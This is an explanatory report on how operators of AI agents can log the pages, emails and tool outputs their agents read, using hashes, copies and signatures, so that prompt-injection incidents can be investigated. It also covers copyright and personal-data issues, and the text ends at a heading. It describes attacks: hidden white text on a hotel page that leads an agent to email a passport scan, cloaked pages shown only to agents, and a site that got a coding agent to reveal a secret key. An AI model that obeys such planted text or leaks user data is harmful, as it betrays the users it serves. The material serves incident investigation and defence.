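An operator that would rather not store other people's pages and emails can log a link or a hash instead of the text. A link takes a few dozen bytes and a SHA-256 hash takes 32. Neither contains the text the agent read, so both depend on the content still existing somewhere else.

### What a link, a hash and a copy each prove

A link, or any other reference such as a file or message identifier, records where the agent looked but not what it retrieved.

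If someone later produces a copy of the content, an investigator can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the log. Nobody has found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match means the copy is identical to the content that was originally hashed. The hash cannot recreate the content if no copy turns up. Older methods such as MD5 and SHA-1 are unsafe here, because an attacker can prepare a harmless page and a malicious page that share a hash, and later hand over the harmless one.

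Suppose an attacker invented the hotel and owned the page with the white text. The agent reads the page on Monday morning and emails the passport scan a minute later. The attacker deletes the page that evening, and an investigator starts work on Thursday.

An investigator who has only a link gets an error page. They can find out who registered the domain, ask the hosting company for a backup, search web archives and check whether other agents opened the same address. This may be enough to make the site look suspicious, but the log contains no evidence that the page included an instruction.

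With a hash as well, the investigator can check any copy that turns up against it. If another victim's operator saved the page and its hash matches, the investigator can read the white line and knows that this agent's tool received it too. If nobody saved the page, the hash doesn't help, because guessing the wording would mean getting every character of the page right.

With a copy, the investigator can read the line immediately, check whether the scan went to the address in it, and rerun the agent without that line.

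| Question | Link | Link and hash | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which site did the agent visit? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the log labels the source |
| Did the page contain an instruction? | Only a guess from other copies | Yes, if a matching copy turns up | Yes |
| Did the instruction cause the act? | No | Only with a matching copy | Yes, with a re-run test |
| Can an honest hotel clear itself? | No | Yes, if it kept the exact page | Yes |

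A hash is more useful for clearing an honest source than for catching an attacker. A real hotel, unlike an attacker, has a reason to keep its page and hand it over, and a match would show that the page had no hidden line. A mismatch is weak evidence against either, because a room price that changed overnight would also cause one.

### How quickly links fail and pages change

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) tested almost a million addresses that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had collected between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, 25% of the pages were gone. The share was 38% for pages collected in 2013, about a fifth for 2021 and 8% for 2023. Usually the site still worked but the page had been removed.

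Social media posts disappear faster. Pew Research Center followed nearly 5 million tweets and found that 3% were gone within a day, 10% within a week and 15% within a month. A post planted to mislead agents would probably disappear sooner, since its author has a reason to remove it.

These figures cover only missing pages. A page that still loads but has different wording counts as available, and it is more dangerous for an investigator because a dead link at least makes the loss obvious. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) looked for archived copies of web pages cited in academic articles. For about 30% of the citations, they found a copy that reliably showed the page as it was when the article came out. The text of the live page differed from that copy in over 75% of these cases.

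DSHR's Blog's *Reference Rot Is Worse Than You Think* (2016) gives the exact count as 184,065 of 241,091. It also reports that where archived copies existed from both before and after publication, the page had changed significantly between the two in about half of cases. An archived copy from roughly the right date can therefore be the wrong version. Klein and Van de Sompel report in *Content referenced in scholarly articles is drifting* that as much as 75% of the content had changed "to some degree in just three years". A new menu item counts as a change, so the share of pages whose meaning changed must be lower.

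Planted instructions can disappear too. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses, mostly from an October 2025 crawl, and two catalogues of internet servers. They confirmed 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems, many of them meant to disrupt or fend off scrapers. Of the 4,608 in ordinary page elements, 34% were gone when the researchers reloaded the pages in January 2026. They attributed this to causes such as expired listings and removed content, and checked by hand in a normal browser that the pages weren't hiding the text from automated visitors.

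Other instructions last a long time. Of the pages for which Khodayari and colleagues found an archived copy from a year before the crawl, 66% already contained an instruction then. An investigator who revisits a page after three months may well find the planted instruction still there, but cannot count on it.

Web archives can recover some lost pages. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* rechecked 5.4 million addresses from Pew's data and found that the archive's copies reduced the share of lost pages from about one in four to one in ten. This probably overstates how much the archive recovers in general, because it has been adding recent pages from Common Crawl, the source of much of Pew's sample. Another 18% of the addresses still worked but had no archived copy. The archive also has trouble capturing pages that need a login, sit behind a paywall, block bots or rely heavily on scripts,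 and an agent working for a logged-in user reads many such pages.

### Pages that only agents see

An investigator can open a link minutes after the agent did and still see a different page. Every visit gives the website details such as the browser's name, the network address and how the browser sets up its connection. The server can use these to recognise an agent and send it content that no person sees, a practice known as cloaking.

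Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested how easily a server can recognise a web agent. They built their own websites and sent six agents and some older kinds of bot to them. Using only technical details, with no record of behaviour over several visits, they could tell all six agents from human visitors and from one another. Features meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to spot.

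*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a test site that showed people ordinary software documentation but asked agents to prove their identity with a secret key from the user's machine. The coding agent Cursor handed over the key with each of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A user who opened the page would have seen nothing wrong. The demonstration covered only one site and one coding tool.

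SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a version with no planted instruction. The security company put five invented résumés online, one of which showed AI visitors grander job titles and achievements than it showed people. Atlas, OpenAI's browser, scored that candidate 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the model the résumés that people see, she scored 26 and came last. The other four candidates' scores did not change, so the altered page almost certainly caused the difference. SPLX sells protection against such attacks, but its method is simple enough for anyone to repeat.

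It is unclear how often real sites do this. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) lists misleading content among the ways sites already respond to bots they detect. Fayolle and colleagues describe a Cloudflare feature that sends suspected bots to computer-generated decoy pages. Khodayari and colleagues consider cloaking-style defences recent and not yet widely adopted.

Agents also get different pages for legitimate reasons. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, announced *Markdown for Agents* in February 2026. It lets a site send a simplified text version to any visitor that asks for one, and coding agents such as Claude Code already ask. Cloudflare makes this version at the moment of the request, so an honest site owner may have no copy of what the agent received, and the owner's file would not match the logged hash.

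An investigator who wants to see the same page again needs to repeat the agent's request, so the log should include the request's headers (the details sent with it) and the network address it came from. Even an exact repeat can fail if the server shows the malicious version only once to each visitor, so a clean page on a later visit is not enough to clear the site.

### Raw bytes or extracted text

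The operator also has to choose which version of the content to hash. An investigator can compare a hash of the bytes received with a file the site kept, or a hash of the text that entered the context with what the model read. If the operator logs only the byte hash, an investigator with a matching copy still has to run the same version of the extraction tool to find out what reached the model. If the operator logs only the text hash, it doesn't cover the hidden parts of the page that extraction discarded. Logging both hashes adds 32 bytes.

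The hash of the bytes should cover the response headers as well as the page. Khodayari and colleagues found 7,887 instructions, just over half of their total, in headers, which browsers don't display. Many fetch tools probably drop the headers before the text reaches the model, but an investigator can't confirm that from a hash of the page alone.

Adverts, clocks and visitor counters are a bigger problem, because they change the hash at every visit even when the article stays the same. Stripping them out before hashing makes a later match more likely, but the hash then no longer covers those parts, and an attacker can buy advertising space and put an instruction there. The hash of the stripped page is useful alongside the hash of the full page, provided the log identifies the stripping rules.

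### Hashing by passage

Hashing each passage separately solves part of this problem. With a list of 200 passage hashes, an investigator who obtains a later copy might find that 199 passages match and can concentrate on the one that doesn't. The list takes up 6.4 KB. The passages have to end at natural breaks such as paragraphs. If the software cuts every 100 words instead, one inserted word shifts all the later cuts, and none of the passages after it will match.

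The operator can also combine the passage hashes into a tree. For a text with four passages, A to D, where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end:

left = H(H(A) ‖ H(B))

right = H(H(C) ‖ H(D))

root = H(left ‖ right)

The log stores only the root. To prove that passage C was in the text, the operator discloses C, the hash of D, and the value *left*. The investigator hashes C, combines the result with the other two values and checks whether the final hash equals the logged root. For a text of 200 passages, the operator would need to disclose only eight hashes, or 256 bytes, along with the passage.

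This lets an operator give a court the planted line from a long email thread without disclosing the medical details elsewhere in it. But someone could work out a short neighbouring passage from its hash, for example by hashing every possible phone number until one matched the hash for D. To prevent this, the operator adds a random value to each passage before hashing it and reveals that value only for the passages it discloses.

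The operator still chooses which passages to disclose, and proving that one passage is in the tree doesn't show what the withheld ones say. If a wiki page listed the payroll server as unused and then warned in the next paragraph that the list was out of date, the operator could prove that the page contained the listing and withhold the warning. An investigator should ask for the surrounding passages or have an independent person read the whole text.

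### Keyed hashes and similarity hashes

The phone-number problem affects any hash of short or predictable content. There are ten billion ten-digit numbers, and a single modern graphics processor can hash them all in seconds. A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so someone who steals the log cannot test guesses without the key.

The drawback of keyed hashes is that an independent investigator also needs the key to test a copy. If the operator loses the key, or claims to have lost it, the investigator can't check any hash in the log, so a keyed log is good evidence only if someone else holds a copy of the key. Ordinary hashes also let two companies discover that their agents read the same malicious page by comparing only the hashes, which doesn't work if each company uses a different key. Ordinary hashes suit public web pages, and keyed hashes suit emails and customer records.

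Similarity hashes give similar texts similar fingerprints, so two visits to the same news page will produce similar fingerprints even if the dates and adverts have changed. They also help an investigator search for near-copies of an attacker's page at other addresses.

A similarity hash is poor proof of what an agent read. Planting a single sentence in a 5,000-word page barely changes its fingerprint, so the hash may not distinguish the poisoned page from the clean one. An attacker can also adjust a harmless page until its fingerprint matches the recorded one. A similarity match is a reason to look at a page more closely, but an investigator needs an exact hash or a copy to establish what the agent received.

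### Proving that the source served the content

A copy or a hash comes from the operator's own log, and the operator may have the most to gain from blaming a website. A suspicious supplier or court will want other evidence that the source sent the content.

Email often comes with such evidence. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending domain's mail server signs the message, and the domain publishes the key for checking the signature. If the operator saves the raw message, a third party can verify it without trusting the operator. The operator should also save the published key when the message arrives, because domains replace their keys and may remove the old ones.

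The signature includes a hash of the message body, so an operator that keeps only the headers still has a body hash signed by the sender's domain. This is much stronger evidence than a hash the operator computed itself.

A valid DKIM signature shows which domain signed an email, but not who wrote it. An attacker can send a properly signed email from their own domain or from an employee's account they have taken over. A failed signature doesn't prove forgery, because mailing lists that add a footer also break it. Some signatures cover only the first part of the body, so someone could add an instruction at the end and the signature would still pass. An investigator should check that the signature covers the suspect passage.

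Few websites sign their pages, although HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, lets a server sign parts of its response, including a hash of the page. An honest hotel would benefit from signing its pages, because nobody could then credibly attribute a forged page to it.

A recording of the connection doesn't fill the gap. Secure web pages travel over TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. Once the server has proved its identity, the server and the client share the same secret keys, and each piece of data carries a checksum made with those keys. TLSNotary's *FAQ* explains that the client can use the keys to change the data afterwards and compute a new, valid checksum. The operator knows that the hotel sent the page, but can't use a recording to prove it to someone who suspects the operator of editing it.

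TLSNotary is an open-source protocol that closes this loophole by adding a third party, called a notary, to the connection. The operator and the notary each hold part of the keys and carry out the encryption together, so the operator cannot forge the page alone. The notary then signs an attestation that the operator can show to others later (TLSNotary, 2023). The operator can reveal part of the page and hide the rest. The notary sees only encrypted data, plus the time, the length of the messages and a few technical details. Others have to trust that the notary didn't collude with the operator, but they can require several notaries, of which only one needs to be honest.

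The protocol is still hard to use for everyday browsing. The joint calculation needs far more bandwidth than the page itself, and TLSNotary describes it as sensitive to network delays. In April 2026, IPTF, an Ethereum privacy group, noted that current tools of this kind support only the older TLS 1.2 or a limited part of TLS 1.3. PSE, the research group behind TLSNotary, plans to have a production-ready version in the second half of 2026.

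For public pages, TLSNotary's FAQ recommends a lower-overhead option: passing the connection through an independent party that can read it. That party could sign a hash of each page. This works for hotel listings but not for a user's bank account, because the independent party could read the account data. Having a web archive save the page involves even less overhead, but the archive is a different visitor from the agent, so a cloaking server may send it a clean version.

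Any of these methods proves only what the server sent to the agent's tool. The operator still has to use the final context to show that the suspect passage reached the model.

### Proving that nobody altered the log

Chained log entries reveal later edits only if someone other than the operator holds the final hash. Until the operator hands over that hash, they can rebuild the whole chain, because the entries don't show when the operator wrote the log.

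A trusted timestamp limits how long someone has to replace both a record and its hash without detection. The operator sends the hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement that the hash existed at that time. The authority never sees the content. One timestamp can cover thousands of entries if the operator sends the root of a hash tree, so hourly timestamps are cheap.

A timestamp can show that a record existed before the operator had any reason to lie. In the hotel case, if the traveller reports the leaked passport on Wednesday and the log entry has a timestamp from Monday, the operator would have had to forge the page two days before anyone complained. If the operator requests a timestamp only once a month, it could have had weeks to rewrite the entry. A timestamp also cannot show that a page is genuine, because an operator can invent a page and have it stamped.

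Sharif's draft log format allows timestamps of this kind and a signature on each entry. It recommends that the separate component that writes the log sign entries with its own key. For high-risk systems, the draft also requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the system, such as sending a message. This gives an investigator firm evidence of whether the agent read a page before or after it acted.

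Deleting an entry, for example because someone has asked for their personal data to be removed, would normally break the chain. The draft therefore replaces the entry with a marker that keeps the original's hash, so that a checker can accept the gap. The marker can also keep a fingerprint of the full content, computed before any redaction, which an investigator could later use to check a copy from elsewhere. Such a leftover hash might itself be personal data. An operator could misuse this feature to remove an awkward entry. The marker would show the deletion and its stated reason, but the investigator would have to check whether anybody had really requested it.

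### The case for keeping no plaintext

Some security companies argue that logs should never hold the text itself. Ben Naim (2026), writing for ARMO, which sells monitoring for cloud systems, argues in *What to Log for AI Agent Activity* that software should remove prompts, outputs and secrets before anything reaches the log, because otherwise every system along the way would hold a copy. The log would keep sizes, labels such as "contains an email address", and hashes computed before the removal. He considers labels alone inadequate, because an auditor could learn from them that an agent leaked something personal on Tuesday, but not what it was or who received it.

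Hashes work well for leaks, the problem Ben Naim has in mind. If a confidential report turns up in a stranger's mailbox, the investigator can hash it and show that a particular model call produced it. Ben Naim acknowledges that the investigator must first recover the document. That is often possible, because the recipient or the victim has a copy and may be willing to share it.

The other copy of incoming content usually belongs to the attacker, who can delete it. The minimum log that Ben Naim proposes includes the address of each resource the agent read and a hash of what each tool returned. With this log, an investigator of the hotel case would know which site the page came from and could check any copy against the hash, but would need a copy to read the white line. The model-call entry includes a hash of the output but not of the input, so even with a matching page, the investigator could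 not tell how much of its text reached the model.

Plaintext is more useful than hashes, labels and sizes for finding out why an agent acted. Without the plaintext, nobody can re-run the agent on what it read, search that content for an email address, or look again at a page that the labelling software wrongly marked as harmless. Ben Naim claims that hashes, labels and sizes give stronger support than plaintext in most investigations, which may be true for proving a disclosure to a regulator.

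His worry about spreading plaintext through many systems is a good reason to keep the text out of the general log, but an operator can still keep it in a separate store that few people can open, as Sharif's draft allows. The operator can then delete the text when it is no longer needed and keep the hashes. After that, it is in the same position as if it had never kept the text, so the deletion date should allow for incidents that take months to discover.

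### When a reference can replace a copy

A reference can replace a copy if the operator can retrieve exactly the same version for as long as an investigator might need it, from a place that neither the suspected source nor the agent can change. Otherwise, the operator should keep the content. A hash is worth logging in either case.

Versioned internal files usually pass this test. For a wiki page, the log needs the revision number, the start and end of the passage the agent read, and a hash of the text that entered the context. The payroll investigator could then recover the false line exactly. Microsoft's Copilot log falls short because its documented fields include neither a version number nor a hash. For code in Git, the usual system for tracking changes to software, the commit identifier and the file's path are enough because the identifier is computed from the content. Uncommitted changes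 need a copy. The operator should also check that the system keeps old versions until the log expires and that the agent has no permission to erase them.

For an email, the log can hold the message identifier and a hash instead of a copy only if the company keeps incoming messages in an archive that users and agents cannot alter. If the messages are only in an ordinary mailbox, the operator should keep the raw message, because the user or a hijacked agent with access to the mailbox may delete the original. In either case, the operator should save the sender's DKIM key.

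Open web pages aren't permanent, so the operator should keep a copy of every page that reaches the context, with its address, the time and the request headers. Even sources that look permanent can lose content. Public software libraries give each release a fixed version number, but they remove releases that turn out to be malicious, which are the ones an investigator will want.

Live tool outputs, such as search results, prices, database answers and messages from other agents, also need copies, because the same request may give a different answer a minute later. A hash alone is nearly useless, since nobody else is likely to have the output to check against it. The exception is an output with only a few possible values. If a tool can report a server only as "in use" or "not in use", an investigator can hash both phrases and see which one matches, but so can anyone else who gets the log.

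## Copyright in the captured material

A log that holds full copies of what an agent read also holds other people's work. Whoever wrote a web page, article or email, or their employer or publisher, usually owns the copyright in it and can object to copies that the law doesn't excuse. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the facts, so a tool result that gives a room price or a server's status normally has no protection. The operator owns much of what its agents read inside the company. The difficult material is text and pictures from outside the company, such as news articles, software documentation and emails from strangers.

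### Passing copies and lasting copies

An agent has to copy a page to read it, first into the fetch tool and then into its context. The agent needs these copies to do its task, and they can disappear when it finishes. The copy in the log stays for months, and the agent doesn't need it to answer the user.

Under US law, something counts as a copy only if it lasts for more than a "transitory duration". In Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings (2008), a federal appeals court found that a buffer holding each moment of a television programme for no more than 1.2 seconds did not make a copy in this sense. A page can sit in an agent's context for hours, so an operator probably couldn't rely on that ruling even for reading the page, and would have to argue that the reading was fair use or that an open website permits it. The ruling is even less likely to cover a log, which is kept much longer.

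The leading cases on AI and copyright concern training, retrieval and generated answers. None concerns a log that an operator keeps to investigate incidents, so any view of how courts would treat such a log has to rely on analogy with other kinds of copying.

### Three US cases on stored copies

US law excuses copying that counts as fair use. Courts decide this case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

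The closest case on the use of copyrighted material as evidence is *Bond v. Blum* (2003), from the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In a child-custody dispute, the father's side copied an unpublished manuscript in which the mother's new husband described killing his own father, to show that the husband's home was unsuitable for children. The husband registered the copyright and sued to keep the manuscript out of court. The judges found fair use, even though the defendants had copied all or nearly all of the work, because they wanted its factual content and their use did not harm its sales. The court also refused to make a blanket rule for evidence. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2011), the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had gone further in *Jartech v. Clancy* (1982), a case about copies of adult films, by treating use in court as fair unless court proceedings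 were one of the work's intended markets.

A.V. v. iParadigms (2009) is the closest case on archives. iParadigms' Turnitin service checked student essays for plagiarism and, if a school chose, stored them to compare with later essays. Four students sued. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *A.V. ex rel. Vanderhye v. iParadigms, L.L.C*, says the Fourth Circuit found fair use because the archive served to detect plagiarism, had nothing to do with the essays' expressive content and didn't replace them in any market. The company had not published the essays or shown them to anyone but the school. The court also noted that Turnitin stored them as code and that its employees didn't read them.

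The argument against the operator starts with the Second Circuit's *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc.* (1994). Texaco employed 400 to 500 research scientists, and the parties picked one at random to represent them. His files contained photocopies of eight complete articles from the *Journal of Catalysis*. He had mostly filed them for later reference and never used five. The court held that the copying was not fair use. It limited its ruling to systematic copying by an institution and left open whether a scientist working independently could have made the same copies.

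### A stored news article and the four factors

Suppose an agent that manages a traveller's bookings cancels a flight after reading a newspaper article that wrongly reports that an airport will close. The operator's log contains the whole article.

The operator would argue that its purpose in keeping the article is to have evidence of what the agent read, not to let anyone consult it as news. *Bond* supports this, and so does *iParadigms*, because Turnitin also stored whole works that it might never need. Courthouse News quotes the *iParadigms* court as explaining that a use can be transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose, without altering the work. But the copying in *Bond* involved one document and a lawsuit already under way, whereas a log copies thousands of pages in case one of them matters.

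That looks more like the filing cabinet at Texaco. The main difference, which favors the log, is that Texaco's scientist kept the articles to read as science, the purpose for which the journal sold them. A log would lose this advantage if employees searched it for articles instead of paying for access, or if agents used it as a cache.

The nature of the work slightly favours the operator when the captured material is a news article, since news reporting is mostly factual. It would count against the operator if the material were a private email, because courts give unpublished work more protection. In *Bond*, the work's unpublished status counted against the defendants but did not decide the case.

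The log holds the entire article, which normally weighs against fair use. *Bond* and *iParadigms* both excused copies of whole works because the purpose called for them. The operator can argue that nobody knows in advance which passage will matter, and that re-running a test requires the same text the model received.

The newspaper would struggle to show a lost sale from a log that only investigators open, but it would have a better argument about lost licence fees. One issue in the Texaco case was whether copying let the company avoid paying for licences or extra subscriptions. An operator would be in a similar position if publishers already sold licences for internal archives. A company that holds a general copying licence should check whether it covers logs.

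These factors probably favour a closed log of openly available pages, but the two most helpful rulings come from the same appeals court and don't bind courts elsewhere. Texaco binds the federal trial courts in New York, where several publishers have sued AI companies.

An attacker who tried to use copyright to suppress evidence would have a weak case. The trial judge in *Bond* called the husband's position frivolous and ordered him to pay four of the defendants about $28,700 in legal fees. The appeals court upheld the award.

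### US rulings on AI retrieval

The newer AI cases involve similar technology, but the companies copy articles to answer their customers' questions, which can take readers away from the publisher. *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* (Diab, 2026) describes suits by magazine, news and reference publishers against the AI companies Cohere and Perplexity. The publishers object to the copies in the retrieval databases as well as to the answers.

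By February 2026, courts had ruled on motions to dismiss in three of the cases Diab surveys, with mixed results on whether AI summaries were too similar to the originals. In April 2025, for instance, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over summaries from ChatGPT and Copilot, finding that they differed from its articles in style, length and sentence structure. No court had yet decided whether summaries that do resemble the original could be fair use. A ruling that a retrieval database is fair use would help an operator, since a log competes less with publishers, but a ruling against one would leave the question of logs open.

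Bartz v. Anthropic deals more directly with keeping copies. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could scan print books it had bought and train its model on books, but refused to excuse copies it had downloaded from pirate websites. Anthropic settled the claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work. A good use for a copy may therefore not excuse how a company obtained it, which matters if an agent has read pirate sites.

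### The EU and UK exception for temporary copies

EU law has no general fair use defence. A copy that the owner hasn't authorised has to fit a listed exception, and the one that suits an agent's reading is for temporary copies, in Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive of 2001. UK law has almost the same wording in section 28A of its copyright act. The copy has to:

- be temporary, and either transient or incidental,
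- be an integral and essential part of a technological process,
- have as its sole purpose a lawful use of the work, or its transmission between other parties by an intermediary, and
- have no independent economic significance.

In 2009, the EU's Court of Justice explained what "transient" means in Infopaq, a case about a Danish company that scanned newspapers for its clients. Its software searched the text for keywords and printed each one with the five words on either side. The court held that a transient copy may last only as long as the process needs it, and that the process must delete it automatically. The printouts did not qualify because a person had to decide when to throw them away.

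A log entry fails for a similar reason. It remains after the agent has finished with the page, for as long as the operator chooses. Automatic deletion after 90 days would not help, because the agent needed the page for only a few minutes.

An operator would struggle to argue instead that the copy is "incidental", because it keeps the log for a separate purpose, later investigations. In 2014 the Court of Justice accepted that the copies a browser stores when someone visits a website are incidental, even though they can outlast the visit. But it required that such copies have no purpose independent of the browsing.

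In Infopaq, the court also held that copying even an 11-word extract can infringe copyright if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. A bare list of server names would probably not qualify, but a columnist's well-crafted sentence might. An operator in the EU or the UK therefore can't assume that every short quotation is legal to store.

### Exceptions for court proceedings and text mining

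The operator's position improves once a dispute begins. Section 45 of the UK act permits anything done for the purposes of judicial proceedings, and the InfoSoc Directive lets EU countries adopt an exception for the proper performance of judicial proceedings. These rules would help an operator that copies the airport article for a court. They are a poor fit for the routine capture of thousands of pages when nobody has complained, though an operator could argue that preserving evidence has to start before the dispute.

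Article 4 of the EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market contains a text-and-data-mining exception, which allows copying of lawfully accessible works for automated analysis. An operator might use it to scan captured pages for planted instructions. But the operator may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires, so the exception is hard to apply to copies kept in case of a future incident. The UK exception covers only non-commercial research.

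Owners can also opt out of the EU exception, and courts have disagreed about what form the opt-out must take. Mondaq's *AI And The Redefinition Of Law In Code* contrasts two rulings from 2024. The Hamburg Regional Court indicated that a clear notice written for human readers could be enough, while the Amsterdam District Court required a machine-readable one for content published online. An operator that relies on this exception should save the page together with the site's opt-out signals, including any notice in its terms.

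### Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice, Case C-250/25, concerns temporary copies and the answers a chatbot produces from them. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over an answer from its Gemini chatbot about a plan to put dolphins in an aquarium by Lake Balaton. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026.

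Szpunar distinguished the technical copies a chatbot makes while retrieving an article from the answer it gives the user. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), an account by a Finnish law firm, he concluded that the text-and-data-mining exception does not cover retrieval in this case, but that the exception for temporary copies may. Without the publisher's permission, the chatbot needs both lawful access to the article and a lawful end use. The end use is not lawful if the answer reproduces the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user has no need to read the original. Reporting the facts is allowed, and so far as Szpunar could tell, Google had not infringed Like Company's rights. He left the final assessment to the Hungarian court.

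If the judges agree, an agent that reads an open page and acts on its facts would face fairly little copyright risk in the EU. The exception still covers only temporary copies, so it would not protect the operator's log.

The case concerns press publishers' special right over online uses of their articles. Szpunar considers that training a model is not an online use. By the same reasoning, storing an article in a closed log probably isn't one either, but ordinary copyright in the article would still apply.

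The opinion does not bind the court, but the judges follow most such opinions (Landauro and Foo, 2026, *Setback for Google*). The court had not ruled by late November, and Rzeczpospolita expects a judgment in 2027 (*Chatbot streścił artykuł o delfinach. Spór o prawa wydawców przed TSUE*).

### Paywalls and site terms

Paywalls weaken the operator's legal position in any country. In Szpunar's analysis, the temporary-copy exception doesn't cover an agent that gets around a paywall, even if it only reads the article. US law prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to a work, whatever happens to the work afterwards. The log should therefore show how the agent gained access, for example through the user's own login.

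A paid subscription makes it lawful to read the material but doesn't necessarily permit storing a copy. Texaco lost its copyright case even though it had increased its subscriptions to the *Journal of Catalysis* from one to three by 1988.

Leaving a page open to everyone isn't consent either. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026) welcomed Szpunar's statement of that principle. The council, which represents publishers and so has an interest in a broad reading, also argues that his reasoning supports opt-outs written in ordinary language in a site's terms.

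Terms of use can also form a contract, and breach of contract is a separate claim from copyright infringement. The students who sued iParadigms had clicked "I Agree" before submitting their essays. The trial court found that agreement enforceable, but the appeals court decided the case on fair use and did not consider the contract (Proskauer, *Are Clickwrap Agreements with Minors Enforceable*, 2009). An agent that clicks a similar button might bind its operator or user to terms that forbid storing pages, and fair use may not be a defence to breaching them. US courts are less willing to enforce terms that are only linked at the foot of a page and require no click.

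### Operator or model provider

Whoever decides to make a copy is usually responsible for it. In the Cartoon Network case, customers recorded programmes on equipment that the cable company ran, and the court treated the customer who pressed the button as the maker of the copy. By analogy, an operator that turns on content capture makes the log copy, even if the log sits on a monitoring company's servers.

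When an agent uses the provider's own search tool, the provider fetches the page and so makes the first copy. It makes another if it stores the model's input to detect abuse. An operator that saves the encrypted results from Anthropic's search tool probably still holds a copy in law, but the operator can't read that copy, so it could hardly substitute for the original.

Companies are already arguing over who is responsible for AI-generated answers. *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* (Varona, 2026) reports Perplexity's claim that it isn't liable for automated responses to users' prompts. In another case, *NYT, Tribune Say Perplexity Can't Fault Users For Bot Outputs* (Moreno, 2026) reports the newspapers' reply that Perplexity built the system with copied news. Both articles describe the parties' arguments, not court rulings.

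Szpunar would hold a chatbot provider responsible if infringement is inherent in its business model or if the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent it. Occasional accidents would not be decisive. An operator could not call full-page logging an accident, because it configures the software to log full pages. It could still show that it respects access restrictions and keeps captured text away from users.

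### Training on the log

An operator with millions of captured pages may want to train a model on them. Doing so weakens its best argument, that it copies only to preserve evidence, and a court would assess the training as a separate use.

US courts have reached different results on whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use. Judge Alsup found that it was in Bartz. Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not shown enough harm to the market for their books, but he warned that such copying will often be illegal. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on 2,243 case summaries owned by Thomson Reuters. It found harm to a developing market for licensing those summaries as training data. The court distinguished ROSS's tool, which cannot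 generate text, from generative AI, so the ruling may not extend to language models. OpenAI's request for a fair use ruling in the news publishers' case was still pending on 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

In the EU, training on the captured material could be easier to justify under copyright law than keeping the log. Szpunar considers that the text-and-data-mining exception covers training in principle, if access was lawful and the owner has not opted out. No exception fits the log as well. But an operator can't justify keeping everything because it may train on it later, since the exception would exclude pages with an opt-out and would not allow the operator to keep the rest after the mining ended.

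How the operator obtained the pages also matters outside the US and Europe. In an interim ruling for OpenAI, the Delhi High Court required that training copies come from lawful sources, not from paywalled sites accessed without permission, according to The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win*. An operator that wants to train on captured text should build a separate collection that excludes the incident log, and check each source's access conditions and opt-outs.

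### Comparing a full copy, an excerpt and a hash

| What the operator keeps | United States | EU and UK | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | A good but untested fair use argument | No exception clearly fits routine capture | Paywalled sources, wide access, reuse as a cache or for training |
| Excerpt around the suspect passage | A stronger argument, because the amount is smaller | Can still infringe if the words are original enough | Long or distinctive quotations |
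| Hash | Almost no risk, because a hash contains none of the author's expression | Almost no risk, for the same reason | Keeping the text after computing the hash |

A smaller excerpt isn't automatically safe in the US. In *Bond*, the Fourth Circuit cited an earlier Supreme Court case that a magazine lost because of the quality of the some 300 words it published from President Ford's unpublished memoirs. A private log would be less harmful than publication, but the case shows that judges consider which words someone copies as well as how many.

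Keeping only excerpts is also difficult in practice, because the operator doesn't know which passage is suspect when the page arrives. The operator has to keep the full text until someone has reviewed it, or rely on a detector that may miss the planted line. Excerpting therefore shortens the time that the operator holds a full copy but doesn't avoid making one. Hashing also requires a full copy, but only for a moment.

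The chance of a lawsuit over a closed log is probably small, since outsiders rarely learn what it contains, but the damages could be large. US courts can award $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, though generally only if the owner registered the work in time. A publisher that sues over something else could also ask for the log and find its articles there. The European Publishers Council complains that publishers lack the information to establish how AI services use their work, and a full log would contain it.

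For open pages in the US, the copyright risk does not seem large enough to justify giving up full copies, because an investigator can do little with a hash alone. The decision is harder in the EU and the UK, where an operator may prefer to keep full copies only for tasks in which the agent can do serious harm. Paywalled articles and sites whose terms forbid storage deserve more caution everywhere. An operator can ask the publisher for permission to store this material, or keep only a hash and an excerpt once someone has checked the page.

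## Personal data of people who appear in the material

An agent's log can hold details about people who have never used the agent and may not know it exists, such as the senders of emails, patients discussed in an attachment and anyone named on a web page. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A phone number or a diagnosis can therefore be the most sensitive part of a captured document, even though copyright does not protect such facts. The UK has kept nearly the same rules in its own law.

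### One question and 200 emails

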